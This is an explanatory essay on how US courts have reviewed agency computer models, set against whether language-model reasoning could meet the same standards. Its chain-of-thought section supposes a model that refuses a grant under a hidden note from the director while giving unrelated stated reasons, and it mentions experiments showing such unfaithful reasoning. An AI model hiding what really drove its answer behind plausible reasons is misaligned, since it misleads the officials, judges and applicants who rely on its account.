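# What courts have demanded of agency computer models, and whether language model reasoning could meet those demands

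## How courts review agency decisions, and what the two kinds of model are

US federal agencies often base decisions on computer models, which are sets of equations and assumptions, run on data, that estimate or predict something the agency needs to know to make its decision. People harmed by a decision can challenge it in court, and for about fifty years judges have ruled on whether agencies adequately explained their models. Agencies now also use language models, which are neural networks trained on text that generate answers word by word and can write out reasons for them. If an agency relies on a language model, what must it be able to explain to a judge?

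Courts review an agency's decision and its reasons under ordinary administrative law, whatever tools the officials used. That law was in place long before either kind of model.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, after more than a decade of attempts to set standards for a growing number of agencies. Its rules for challenging an agency in court apply unless another statute replaces them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025).

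One part of the Act governs how agencies make rules, which are regulations that bind people generally. Under section 553 of the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees*, the agency first publishes a notice with the substance of the proposed rule and the legal authority for it. Anyone may then send in "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider these and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. Lawyers call this procedure notice and comment, and courts also require the agency to answer significant comments. Some matters are exempt, including policy statements, grants, benefits and contracts. Courts read the exceptions for whole subjects such as benefits narrowly, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. A decision on one person's permit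 or claim is usually not a rule, so the public gets no chance to comment on any model the agency used to make it.

Another part, Section 706 of the U.S. Code's title on *Government Organization and Employees*, directs a court to "set aside" an agency's action if the court finds it "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges have developed those words into a test called arbitrary-and-capricious review, under which they decide whether the action is reasonable and reasonably explained.

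The court normally applies the test to the administrative record, the documents and evidence that were before the agency when it decided. The Congressional Research Service compares this to an appeal from a trial, where the higher court works from the lower court's record and hears no new witnesses. The statute refers to "the whole record" without defining it, and *Administrative Records and the Courts* (Gavoor 2018) describes judges as still undecided about what belongs in it. This uncertainty matters when officials consult a language model, because a judge can ordinarily examine a question put to the model, or its answer, only if somebody kept it and put it in the record.

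An agency that loses in court may get another chance. Setting a decision aside has traditionally meant vacating it, so that it has no legal effect on anyone. The court can also remand the decision, or send it back to the agency for a better explanation or a new decision. In limited circumstances, lower courts remand a decision but leave it in force. Whether a judge may cancel a regulation for the whole country, or only for the people who sued, is in dispute. The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to settle this, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*.

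Courts review only final agency action, so many uses of a model never reach a judge. McGarity and Wagner (2003), in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, reviewed thirty years of lawsuits over models at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Courts could review the agency's use of a model to support a rule or permit once that rule or permit was final. They traditionally did not review models that staff used internally, for instance to set priorities, and they mostly did not review the mere publication of a model's results. When the tobacco industry sued over EPA's assessment of the risks of secondhand smoke, a federal appeals court refused to review it because publishing the assessment had no direct legal consequences, even though other governments might restrict smoking in response. By the same logic, a court probably could not review an agency's use of a language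 model to sort its mail, but it could review the use of one to supply a finding for a final rule.

### Two decisions from June 1983

The Supreme Court gave arbitrary-and-capricious review its modern form in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983) (*State Farm*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered carmakers to equip new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1977 it assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags and 40% automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to install automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of those belts permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on enough added safety to justify a cost of about $1 billion, and it withdrew the requirement.

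All nine justices faulted the agency for failing to discuss an airbag requirement. This was the obvious alternative if detachable belts were the problem, since the agency still considered airbags effective. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons in court for not requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of putting them in small cars. The justices refused to consider those reasons because an agency's decision must be judged on the reasons the agency itself gave when it made the decision.

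The opinion lists four grounds on which a rule is normally arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

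The list reflects an agency's general duty to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Review is narrow, and judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They also may not repair a bad explanation by supplying a reason the agency never gave, but they will uphold an unclear explanation if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached its decision.

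The justices divided five to four over how much explanation is enough. Surveys found that belt use had more than doubled among drivers whose cars had automatic belts. The agency discounted the surveys, partly because those buyers were unusual, and the majority left that judgment to the agency's expertise. But the majority would not let the agency simply cite "substantial uncertainty". An automatic belt keeps working until someone unhooks it, so inertia favors its use, and the agency had not addressed this. The four dissenters thought the explanation was adequate, though not exemplary. The rule that an agency must give some reason was therefore firm from the start, but the justices disagreed about whether a thin one was enough.

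Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the same justices had deferred much more to an agency's scientific prediction in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The case concerned a table of environmental effects that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted its boards to use in licensing every nuclear power plant. The table assumed that long-lived waste, once sealed underground in salt, would never leak. The Commission admitted that water might get in after an earthquake fault, a meteor strike or human digging, but judged the chance small. Its staff estimated that a large enough meteor would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years. They also modeled the flow of contaminated water from a failed site and found the consequences insignificant. An appeals court had still struck down the assumption because it kept uncertainty about leaks from affecting any licensing decision.

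The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It reasoned that the assumption served a limited purpose and that other assumptions in the table went in the opposite direction, such as the assumption that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site closed. The Commission was also making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", and the Court said that a court reviewing such predictions "must generally be at its most deferential".

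The justices repeated that phrase in a 2025 environmental case, as the law firm Fredrikson notes, and Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the newer ruling stretches deference well past scientific judgments. In *Baltimore Gas*, though, the justices deferred to a prediction whose weak points the agency had already named. The record held more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony, and the justices stressed that the Commission had digested the material and disclosed every substantial risk. They also deferred to the agency's own expertise, and it is not obvious that an answer from a general-purpose language model would count as that.

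Judges have reason to want a model's weak points named because, as the legal scholars Fisher et al. point out, computational models and scientific vocabulary can hide incompetence, capture by special interests or political manipulation. In 1981, the federal appeals court in Washington insisted in *Sierra Club v. Costle* that responsibility for a policy decision stays with the agency rather than the computer. But Fisher et al. report that earlier scholars who reviewed court opinions concluded that judges mostly accept agency science without examining it closely.

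### What is inside an agency computer model

McGarity and Wagner divide a typical EPA model into data and assumed relationships, usually equations, which together yield a prediction. Their example is a river where the agency fears fish will die. The data are the river's flow and temperature, the nitrogen in the water and the density of algae. An equation combines these into an estimate of chlorophyll-a, the green pigment in algae, and the agency treats a high estimate as a warning of fish kills.

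Suppose, with invented numbers and only one input, that the equation adds 2 micrograms of chlorophyll-a per liter for every 0.1 milligram of nitrogen per liter, and that the agency expects fish to die above 25 micrograms. For a river with 1.5 milligrams of nitrogen, the equation predicts 15 × 2 = 30 micrograms, so the agency acts. A factory owner who thinks the 2 should be 1.5 can redo the calculation, get 22.5, and argue that no action is needed. Rerunning a model with a different assumption to see how much the result changes is called a sensitivity test. Here it would show that the whole decision depends on one number, which the agency would have to defend.

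Every part of such a model is open to similar questions, such as whether the measurements represent the whole river and whether there are enough of them. Good studies are often unavailable, and McGarity and Wagner observe that many of the relationships in EPA's models rest on untested theory or on policy. One example is the cautious assumption that the risk from a cancer-causing chemical rises in a straight line with the dose. Agencies also recalibrate models as new data come in, so the version in a given case may not be the final one.

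This lets people challenge the model, though it doesn't make the model right. McGarity and Wagner read the cases to mean that an agency should survive a complaint about inadequate notice if it describes the model, identifies its assumptions, explains why they hold in the particular context and asks for comments on them. To do this, someone at the agency must be able to write the assumptions down.

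### How a language model produces an answer and its reasons

A language model starts from text, usually a question with any instructions or documents the user supplies. Software splits the text into words and pieces of words and converts them into numbers. Layers of arithmetic then turn those numbers into a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

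The arithmetic depends on parameters, the numbers the model multiplies by and adds. Large models have billions of them, set by training rather than by hand. They start as random values, and a program adjusts them in small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a large body of text. Further training adjusts them so that the model produces more of the answers that people or automatic checks score highly.

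A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a juggler who has 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. A model asked how many blue golf balls there are can reply with just the number 4. If the user shows it a worked example first, or just adds "Let's think step by step", it writes that half of 16 is 8, half of 8 is 4, and the answer is 4. Newer systems, which developers call reasoning models, write out such steps without being asked to.

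The survey's notation for this is T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a question x and some context C and returns the thoughts T and the answer A. M generates the thoughts as text by the same process as the answer, and they are not a log of the arithmetic inside M.

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Reasoning can be plausible, and even correct, without being faithful. In the juggler illustration, the answer is 4 with or without the steps, so a reader can't tell from the steps alone whether the model needed them. It might have seen the puzzle in training. An agency official might ask a model whether an applicant qualifies for a grant and paste in documents that include a note that the director would prefer a refusal. The model then writes a refusal with sensible reasons drawn from the eligibility rules. The note may have influenced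 the answer even though the reasons don't mention it. Experimenters have produced similar mismatches by planting hints in questions.

The written steps can affect the answer, because each new word depends on the text so far, including those steps. The model may therefore use an intermediate result such as the 8, but nothing guarantees that it does. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on how well the steps describe how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues describe another kind of reward that scores each step. That should produce better steps, but a step can be correct and still have played no part in the answer. The survey also warns that reasoning models often give responses that are better structured and "superficially persuasive", which makes their errors harder to spot.

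### Where the assumptions are

A person chose each assumption in the river model and can list them all. A judge applying the first *State Farm* ground, reliance on factors Congress did not intend, can check the inputs for forbidden ones. A language model's working assumptions are spread over learned parameters that nobody wrote. No single parameter stands for "nitrogen feeds algae" or "the director's wishes don't count", and a judge would learn nothing from a list of them all. The chain of thought looks like a list of assumptions because it gives reasons in sentences, so it matters a great deal here whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

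The two kinds of model differ in degree. Agencies also use statistical models fitted to data, and nobody picks the final numbers in those either. An analyst might choose nitrogen, flow and temperature as inputs, assume that each has a straight-line effect, and let a fitting procedure find the three multipliers that best match past measurements. The analyst did not choose the multipliers but can print them, say what each one means and notice if one has the wrong sign. This kind of checking gets much harder with hundreds of inputs and thousands of branching rules, though every rule can still be read. It is far harder still with a language model, but officials can write down some of their choices, including which model they used, what they asked it, which documents they gave it and what they did with the reply.

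## Courts require agencies to disclose and defend their models, 1973 to 1983

In the early 1970s, judges began pressing agencies to publish choices such as which data they used and what they did with the data. Much of the pressure came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, partly because Congress sent challenges to national air pollution standards there. Two of its judges, Harold Leventhal and Patricia Wald, wrote the main opinions in four cases that still shape what courts require of an agency that relies on a model.

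### Data that only the agency had seen

The earliest of these cases, the D.C. Circuit's *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), did not involve a computer model. In 1971 EPA limited dust from kilns at new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. The Clean Air Act required a limit that plants could achieve, and EPA relied mainly on tests at existing plants, including one in Pennsylvania where a kiln had released only 0.20 pounds per ton. When EPA proposed the limit, it published a summary of the results but not the Pennsylvania plant's location or the test method. Manufacturers got the details in April 1972, four months after EPA had made the limit final.

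One manufacturer gave the figures to Ralph Striker, an engineer who knew pollution controls at cement plants. He argued that the test's figures for gas flow and raw material could not both be right. Heating the raw material drives off carbon dioxide in a fairly fixed proportion, so the amount of gas leaving the chimney should correspond to the amount of rock going in. He calculated from the reported gas flow that the kiln was taking in about 22 tons an hour, but the testers had recorded 44. He trusted the weight, which is easy to measure, and concluded that the testers had badly underestimated the gas. His correction doubled the dust estimate to about 0.40 pounds, well over EPA's limit.

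The court had already sent the record back once so that EPA could respond. EPA put Striker's analysis in the file but did not answer it, so Leventhal sent the case back again. He wrote that the judges were not competent to decide whether Striker was right, but that EPA had to discuss a criticism of this kind. An agency should not base a rule on data that is, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency". It should generally disclose the basis for a rule when it proposes the rule or, if a deadline prevents that, as the information becomes available.

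Leventhal put limits on this duty. An agency need not answer every comment, and a critic has to show why an alleged mistake might have changed the result. But he refused to let EPA's lawyers play down the tests in court after EPA had publicly relied on them. He also said that an agency citing scientific literature should identify the particular findings it relied on, because a general reference to a whole work won't help it much. A general reference to a language model's training data would presumably not help it much either.

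The court also questioned EPA's reliance on inspectors to judge smoke by eye. The rule barred smoke that trained inspectors judged to block more than 10% of the light. In an earlier government test, six inspectors had looked at a plume known to block no light. All six rated it above zero, and three rated it above 20%. EPA had to show that inspectors could judge 10% with reasonable accuracy. After several years of litigation, EPA answered the court's questions, and the court upheld the cement standards in 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

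### A model that nobody could check against the facts

Leventhal made similar demands of an economic model in the D.C. Circuit's *American Public Gas Association v. Federal Power Commission* (1977). The Commission set the prices producers could charge for natural gas sold across state lines. In 1976 it nearly tripled the price of gas from the newest wells, from 52 cents to $1.42 per thousand cubic feet. The largest part of the increase was 43 cents for the producers' income tax, which the Commission calculated from a model of one typical well. The model subtracted the tax a producer saves by deducting drilling costs early, then added tax at 48% on the well's later profits.

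Leventhal ruled that the Commission could use a model if it adequately explained and justified its assumptions. Consumer groups had wanted it to use the producers' actual tax returns, and complained that economic models "tell you nothing about the real world". Leventhal rejected the returns because they mixed gas with oil and other business, and because Congress had just abolished a large tax break for most producers, which made old returns a poor guide to future taxes.

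But the judges also demanded a fuller explanation because real tax data was lacking. Leventhal wrote that "in the absence of empirical confirmation of accuracy" the Commission had to provide "a complete analytical defense of its model" and a reasoned response to each objection. On this reasoning, an agency must explain its model most fully when nobody can test the output. That is a problem for language models, which an agency can often test against known answers but can't easily explain.

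The Commission had to defend its model against the consumers' argument that a producer who keeps drilling might never pay the tax. If the producer drills Well 2 while Well 1 is earning profits, the drilling costs can cancel those profits, so the producer owes no tax even though customers have already paid for it in the price of gas from Well 1. The Commission answered that it would subtract the tax saved by drilling Well 2 when it set the price of gas from Well 2, with an adjustment for the delay, so customers would get their money back later. The court examined this answer and accepted it. Because the answer held only if the Commission kept using the same method, the court made that a condition of its approval. One of the three judges, Charles Fahy, dissented because he feared that the major oil companies could postpone taxes in ways the model did not account for.

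The D.C. Circuit was much less satisfied with the Commission's estimate of how much gas each foot of drilling would add. The estimate used figures from an industry association, and the Commission conceded that it did not know some of the assumptions behind them. Another court had blocked its attempt to collect its own data. Leventhal found a "bare minimum" of support and approved the estimate "with more of a sigh than a whoop", warning that future price orders would need something more solid. An agency that buys a language model from a company may know just as little about how the company built it. The gas ruling is weak support for relying on such a model, because the judges accepted the Commission's incomplete knowledge during an energy crisis, when it had no better data.

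### What courts may not add

In the same years, the D.C. Circuit sometimes went further and faulted agencies for not offering procedures that no statute required, such as letting opponents cross-examine the agency's experts. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). The case involved an earlier version of the table of nuclear waste effects that the Court later upheld in *Baltimore Gas*. The nuclear regulators had held a hearing and taken written comments but had not allowed cross-examination, and the D.C. Circuit had overturned part of their rule because it found the procedures inadequate.

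The justices reversed without dissent. They held that Congress had set the minimum procedures for making rules, and that agencies could add to them but courts generally could not. They reasoned that if judges could decide afterwards that an agency should have offered more procedures, agencies would protect themselves by holding something like a trial for every rule.

Judges could still ask whether the record supported a decision and whether the agency had explained it, and the justices sent the nuclear case back for that review. A court could no longer order an agency to let opponents question a model's builders unless a statute gave the opponents that right, but it could still find the agency's explanation of the model inadequate and send the decision back.

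*Vermont Yankee*'s effect on the duty to disclose data was less clear. The Administrative Procedure Act requires notice of a proposed rule's substance but does not mention test results, so the demand in *Portland Cement* depends on the view that people can't comment usefully on evidence they haven't seen. Congress had already settled the question for most air pollution rules by amending the Clean Air Act in 1977. The D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983) explains that the amendments require EPA to publish, with each proposal, a summary of its data, the methods it used to obtain and analyze them, and its main legal and policy reasons. EPA must also keep a public file, called a docket, and base the final rule entirely on what is in it.

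The two EPA model cases of the early 1980s arose under this stricter law, so the courts' demands for disclosure may not fully apply to other agencies. The requirement of a reasonable explanation applies more readily, because Congress copied the Clean Air Act's test for it from the Administrative Procedure Act.

### *Sierra Club v. Costle*

The D.C. Circuit gave the most complete list of an agency's duties when it uses a model in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). Environmental groups and electric utilities had both challenged EPA's 1979 limits on pollution from new coal-fired power plants. Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which harms the lungs. Plants can remove most of it with scrubbers, which spray a chemical such as lime into the exhaust. EPA considered requiring every new plant to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide, which was known as full control. It chose variable control, a sliding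 scale that let a plant burning low-sulfur coal remove as little as 70% if its remaining emissions were low enough.

The Sierra Club wanted full control. EPA defended the looser rule with an econometric model, a set of economic equations that forecast which plants utilities would build, how much they would run each one and what this would cost. The forecasts extended to 1995 because few plants covered by the new rule would be operating before then.

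The crucial assumption was that utilities minimize cost. Scrubbers make a new plant more expensive to build and run, and old plants did not have to meet the new limits. If EPA raises the cost of new plants, a utility trying to save money will keep its old, dirty plants going longer and build and use fewer clean ones. A stricter limit on new plants could then leave total pollution no lower. The Sierra Club called this a "perverse hypothesis", but the model's forecasts for the established "wet" type of scrubber bore it out:

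| Forecast for 1995 | Variable control (70% to 90%) | Full control (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide from all power plants | 20.6 million tons | 20.6 million tons |
| Yearly cost above the old standard | $3.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Cost per ton of sulfur dioxide avoided | $1,161 | $1,323 |
| Capacity of coal-burning plants | 533 gigawatts | 521 gigawatts |
| Waste sludge from scrubbers | 50 million tons | 55 million tons |

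Both options avoided 3.1 million tons of pollution a year compared with the old standard, and dividing each option's yearly cost by that figure gives its cost per ton. Although the totals were equal, the East would have 300,000 tons less pollution under variable control than under full control, and the West 200,000 tons more.

EPA acknowledged that these forecasts were uncertain. Its head said that changing a few initial assumptions could alter the outcome "dramatically", and that real utility managers might not always choose the cheapest option. A working group from several agencies reviewed the assumptions and had some of them changed. EPA published the new results and discussed them at a public hearing in December 1978.

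After EPA issued the final rule, the Sierra Club asked it to reconsider, arguing that the model assumed too low a price for oil and too much growth in nuclear power. EPA ran two sensitivity tests without changing the other assumptions. Higher oil prices alone did not significantly change how the options compared. With higher oil prices and less nuclear power, full control produced lower national emissions for the first time, by 100,000 tons. EPA estimated that this would cost another $1.8 billion, an increase of more than 40%.

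That works out to $18,000 for each extra ton, compared with an average of $1,323 under full control in the original forecast. The 100,000 tons were only about half a percent of the original national total. EPA kept the sliding scale. It noted that the benefit would go mainly to the West and the region around Texas, and that regulators could set tighter limits on individual plants where the air needed protection.

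The D.C. Circuit agreed that the tests were consistent with the rule, even though the ranking on emissions had flipped. The judges evidently did not expect a model's result to survive every reasonable change in its assumptions, as long as the agency's decision still made sense. EPA's decision did, because the law told it to weigh cost and energy as well as pollution. EPA ran the tests after issuing the rule, which could have been a problem. But it had used them to decide the Sierra Club's formal request, and the court was reviewing that decision too, so the tests were more than arguments that lawyers had prepared for the lawsuit.

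Wald had some sympathy for the complaint that the model was unreliable. Such models, she wrote, are "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation", and their results can change drastically if someone adjusts a key assumption even slightly. She upheld EPA's use of this one because the agency had met a series of demands, several of which she took from Leventhal's opinions:

- The agency must explain the model's assumptions and method. EPA had described the model and its key assumptions in the proposed rule and background documents.
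- It must answer objections with reasons, as in the gas case. EPA had explained why expensive scrubbers might keep old plants running, and the judges were "hard pressed" to think of a better assumption about how utilities behave.
- A rational connection must run from the data through the assumptions and results to the agency's conclusions. The judges checked EPA's account for consistency "within the limits of our competence" and looked for signs that the design of the model had skewed the results.
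- The public must be able to see the assumptions and data, and the agency must consider the comments it receives.
- The agency must admit uncertainty where it exists. The judges said that EPA's awareness of the model's limits reassured them.
- Responsibility for the policy decision must stay with the agency "rather than the computer".

EPA did not open all of its modeling to formal public comment. It modeled a newer "dry" type of scrubber only after the hearing and the close of the formal comment period. But the judges found that the forecasts for wet scrubbers already showed clear advantages for the sliding scale.

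To support her point about agencies handing their responsibility to a computer, Wald cited Leventhal's remark in the gas case that economic models come "robed in the elegance of high-speed computers" but are at bottom extrapolations from past experience. She did not explain how a court would recognize such an agency, but the facts give some guidance. EPA officials chose which standards the model would compare, and they weighed its results.

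Even the 70% minimum came from people, not from the model. It began as something like a hunch, prompted by what dry scrubbers might achieve, and it did best when EPA tested it against the alternatives. EPA's lawyer described it as a "convenient cut" between levels the agency had already analyzed and could not say why it wasn't 67% or 72%, but the judges upheld it. The ruling may help an official who gets an idea from a language model, if the agency then tests the idea by other means and can defend the result.

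### How simple a model may be

Two years later, Wald had to decide when a model leaves out too much. Lead was a cheap way to give gasoline the octane that modern engines needed, but it poisoned children. EPA had long set looser lead limits for small refineries than for large ones. In October 1982 it set a single limit for all refineries, 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, and gave the small ones until July 1983 to meet it.

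To find out whether small refineries could comply, a contractor for EPA used a Department of Energy model that treated all of them as one refinery with average costs and equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two refineries of equal size need 0.6 and 1.6 grams of lead per gallon to make gasoline they can sell. Their average of 1.10 meets the limit, so the model shows compliance, although the second refinery could comply only by buying high-octane ingredients or "lead credits", which let one refinery use lead that another had been allowed but did not need. Treating them as one refinery amounted to assuming that refineries could trade ingredients without limit and at no cost. The contractor acknowledged that this made compliance look easier than it was.

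The D.C. Circuit held that the refiners were too late to raise technical objections because they had not challenged the method during the comment period. It still reviewed the averaging, because an agency must justify a model's key assumptions even if nobody objects to them. Judges defer to the agency on whether a more elaborate model is worth the extra cost and complexity. Wald wrote that they can overturn a decision on this ground only when the model is "so oversimplified" that it cannot reasonably support the agency's conclusions.

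EPA had not worked out how many small refineries could buy the ingredients and lead credits they needed, or at what price, but the court found enough evidence that a market would exist. Refineries already traded ingredients, and some businesses made gasoline entirely from purchased ones. Seventeen small refineries lacked a key piece of equipment and probably could not have made saleable gasoline without buying ingredients, even with three or four grams of lead per gallon. Lead credits were new, but the industry was competitive, and EPA had seen similar trading develop under other programs.

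But the court struck down the rule's temporary limit of 1.90 grams for small refineries, which took effect three days after EPA published the rule. The court held that EPA had not given adequate notice, and it found little evidence that an untested credit market would develop fast enough, according to ELR's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). The trading assumption was therefore reasonable for a limit eight months away but not for one that applied almost at once, so judges had to know what EPA was using it for before they could assess it.

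Ten years after *Portland Cement*, EPA was still disclosing its evidence late. It put several of the contractor's studies in the docket in the last two days of the comment period, and others two days before it issued the rule. Wald called this "highly improper", but the court upheld the 1.10 limit.

EPA also gave weak reasons for regulating small refineries at all, but the judges found support for doing so in the record. This part of the case concerned health rather than the refinery model. In August 1982 EPA had proposed to treat small refineries leniently because they mostly served rural areas, where it considered lead a smaller problem. By October it had changed its mind because they could send gasoline to cities by pipeline, but it had almost no evidence that they did.

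The judges looked for evidence themselves. They found that the refiners' own survey implied that at least 16% of small refineries' leaded gasoline went into pipelines. The refiners had also estimated that small refineries sold 23% of their output directly in urban areas. The judges added the two figures and concluded that at least 39% reached cities. They also cited a national survey in which 2.1% of rural children had dangerous levels of lead in their blood, compared with 4.0% of all children.

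Wald accepted that a court may not supply reasons an agency never gave, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *State Farm* later that year. She thought this case was different because EPA had said that lead from small refineries endangered health and had only failed to spell out why. Quoting an earlier case, she held that EPA had not crossed "the line from the tolerably terse to the intolerably mute".

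The distinction is smaller than it sounds. EPA had relied on pipelines, and much of the judges' 39% came from direct sales to cities, which EPA's final notice did not discuss. But EPA had known about those sales and had hired a contractor to study them, and the figures were in the record, where the judges could add them up. If a finding's only support were a language model's answer, a sympathetic judge would have no comparable evidence to search.

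## Courts ask whether a model fits the case and has been tested, 1983 to 2004

An agency can do everything *Sierra Club v. Costle* required, from publishing its assumptions to answering its critics, and still use a model that gives the wrong answer. In a series of cases between 1983 and 2004, challengers argued that this had happened. Some said the agency had never validated its model, that is, checked its outputs against measurements or known correct answers. Others accepted that the model might work for most factories or chemicals but argued that it did not fit theirs. Judges were more receptive to arguments about fit, although one of the best-known cases of the period was about validation.

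### An untested model on the shore of Lake Erie

In 1976 EPA used a computer model called Urban RAM to limit sulfur dioxide from two power plants near Cleveland, Eastlake and Avon Lake. The plants' owner sent EPA studies showing that the model predicted significantly more sulfur dioxide than instruments measured in the surrounding air. EPA dropped the model and in 1980 used another, CRSTER, to set limits about four times as high. Eastlake's limit rose from 1.43 to 5.65 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU of heat from its fuel, and Avon Lake's from 1.15 to as much as 4.65. The plants had never met the 1976 limits, and they would have had to cut their emissions even to meet the new ones. Four eastern states and a local lung association argued that the new limits were too loose.

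CRSTER predicts how smoke spreads after it leaves a chimney. The user enters data such as the chimney's height, the sulfur in the fuel, the shape of the land and at least a year of weather. The model calculates the sulfur dioxide level at 180 imaginary sensors in five rings around the plant. It makes simplifying assumptions, for instance about how constant the wind is. Everyone in the case seemed to agree that Lake Erie significantly affected how the smoke spread, but the record had no information about the effect.

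EPA had tested CRSTER at four other power plants, one on Cape Cod Bay and three in southern Ohio. The user's manual called it "generally accurate within a factor of 2", so if it predicted 0.10 parts per million, the actual concentration could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20. The national standard let the 24-hour average exceed 0.14 parts per million once a year, so an area's compliance depended on its second-worst day. CRSTER consistently predicted too little sulfur dioxide for that day, so it tended to understate the risk to public health.

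In February 1986, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, held in *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986) that EPA had acted arbitrarily in using CRSTER at these plants without testing it there. The model had performed poorly in the four earlier tests, and the size of its error depended on local conditions, so those results could not be used to predict its accuracy beside Lake Erie. A test at the site was possible, though it would take at least a year of measurements, and EPA's own guidelines recommended checking models against measured data. One of the three judges would not join this part of the ruling until he had heard what kind of testing the parties proposed.

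EPA asked the court to reconsider, but that August, in *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), the Sixth Circuit stood by its decision. The judges stressed that EPA had reversed itself and was allowing what they called "400% more" sulfur dioxide without any test at the site. (The new limit was four times the old one, which is 300% more, but the discrepancy did not affect the outcome.) They also narrowed the ruling, saying they were not requiring "that all models be validated at all sites". They had planned to choose a testing program themselves, but EPA and some of its opponents preferred to start again at the agency, so the court remanded the case.

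The ruling's reach is unclear even within the Sixth Circuit. In 1980 the same court had let EPA rely on modeling instead of monitoring to decide that part of an Ohio county had unhealthy air, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cincinnati Gas & Elec. Co. v. Costle* (1980). EPA had also not complied with a 1978 order about monitoring emissions in Ohio, and McGarity and Wagner suspect that the judges' frustration over this influenced the Lake Erie ruling. They call the case a "notorious exception".

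### Models that survived without good test results

As McGarity and Wagner read the general rule, an agency may use an untested model if it rationally explains why the model suits the facts. They cite a 1976 case in which the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld an EPA air model with a large potential for error. EPA had explained that the errors were high mainly for short-term predictions and that cautious assumptions in the model made up for them. Those assumptions are an important difference from CRSTER, which tended to underestimate pollution on the worst days.

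In *National Wildlife Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's use of a model with a known error rate. EPA was deciding how far paper mills had to reduce pollution from bleaching. It rejected the stricter of two options for existing mills partly because it expected the cost to bankrupt at least one company. EPA based this forecast on the Z-score, Edward Altman's 1968 formula for reducing a company's finances to a single number. It compared scores before and after companies paid for the new equipment, and treated a fall below 1.81 as a sign of bankruptcy. Among the 29 public companies the rule covered, EPA predicted that the cheaper option would cause no additional bankruptcies, while the stricter one would push the scores of "one or more" companies below 1.81.

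Environmental groups objected that the formula was out of date, that Altman had designed it for smaller companies, that it was wrong at least 15% of the time and that EPA had used only one year of data. The judges rejected all four objections. Altman had confirmed in 1993 that the formula still worked, and had illustrated it with large companies such as Chrysler. The judges were not much troubled by a 15% error rate, because bankruptcy depends partly on what managers and creditors decide. Altman recommended collecting several years of data but recognized that this was not always practical.

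This was generous to EPA. If the formula misjudges 15% of companies, it would get about four of the 29 wrong, and EPA's forecast may have rested on just one company. Some of the error might cancel out when EPA compares a company with itself, but the opinion doesn't discuss this. McGarity and Wagner also point out that the judges defended the formula themselves rather than relying on EPA to do so, which is awkward because *State Farm* bars courts from supplying an agency's reasons. However, EPA also had support beyond the formula. It forecast that the stricter option would close more mills, and found that it would remove little additional toxic pollution.

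Altman's formula had a track record, so the environmental groups could quote an error figure for it and the judges could ask whether an error of that size mattered. CRSTER had no such record beside Lake Erie, so nobody could quote a figure for its error there. These cases therefore don't establish a permitted error rate somewhere between 15% and a factor of two.

### A disputed ruling on cancer risk

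The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, reviewed a model much more strictly in 1983. The year before, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had banned a foam insulation from homes and schools because it gives off formaldehyde gas. The Commission had measurements from 1,164 insulated homes and a laboratory study in which 240 rats breathed formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 parts per million. Within two years, 103 of the rats developed nasal cancer.

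People in the insulated homes were exposed to an average of about 0.08 parts per million over nine years, nearly 180 times less than the rats. To estimate the risk at such low levels, the Commission used a computer model called Global 79. For someone who spent 16 hours a day in an insulated home for nine years, the model put the added risk of cancer between zero and 51 in a million, with no single best estimate.

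Chief Judge Clark (1983), in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, overturned the ban because the model's data were inadequate. Clark wrote, "To make precise estimates, precise data are required." The occupants of 827 of the homes had complained about the insulation, so the sample probably did not represent the average insulated home. Clark also thought a single rat study was too little evidence, because the model's prediction would have changed "drastically" if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer.

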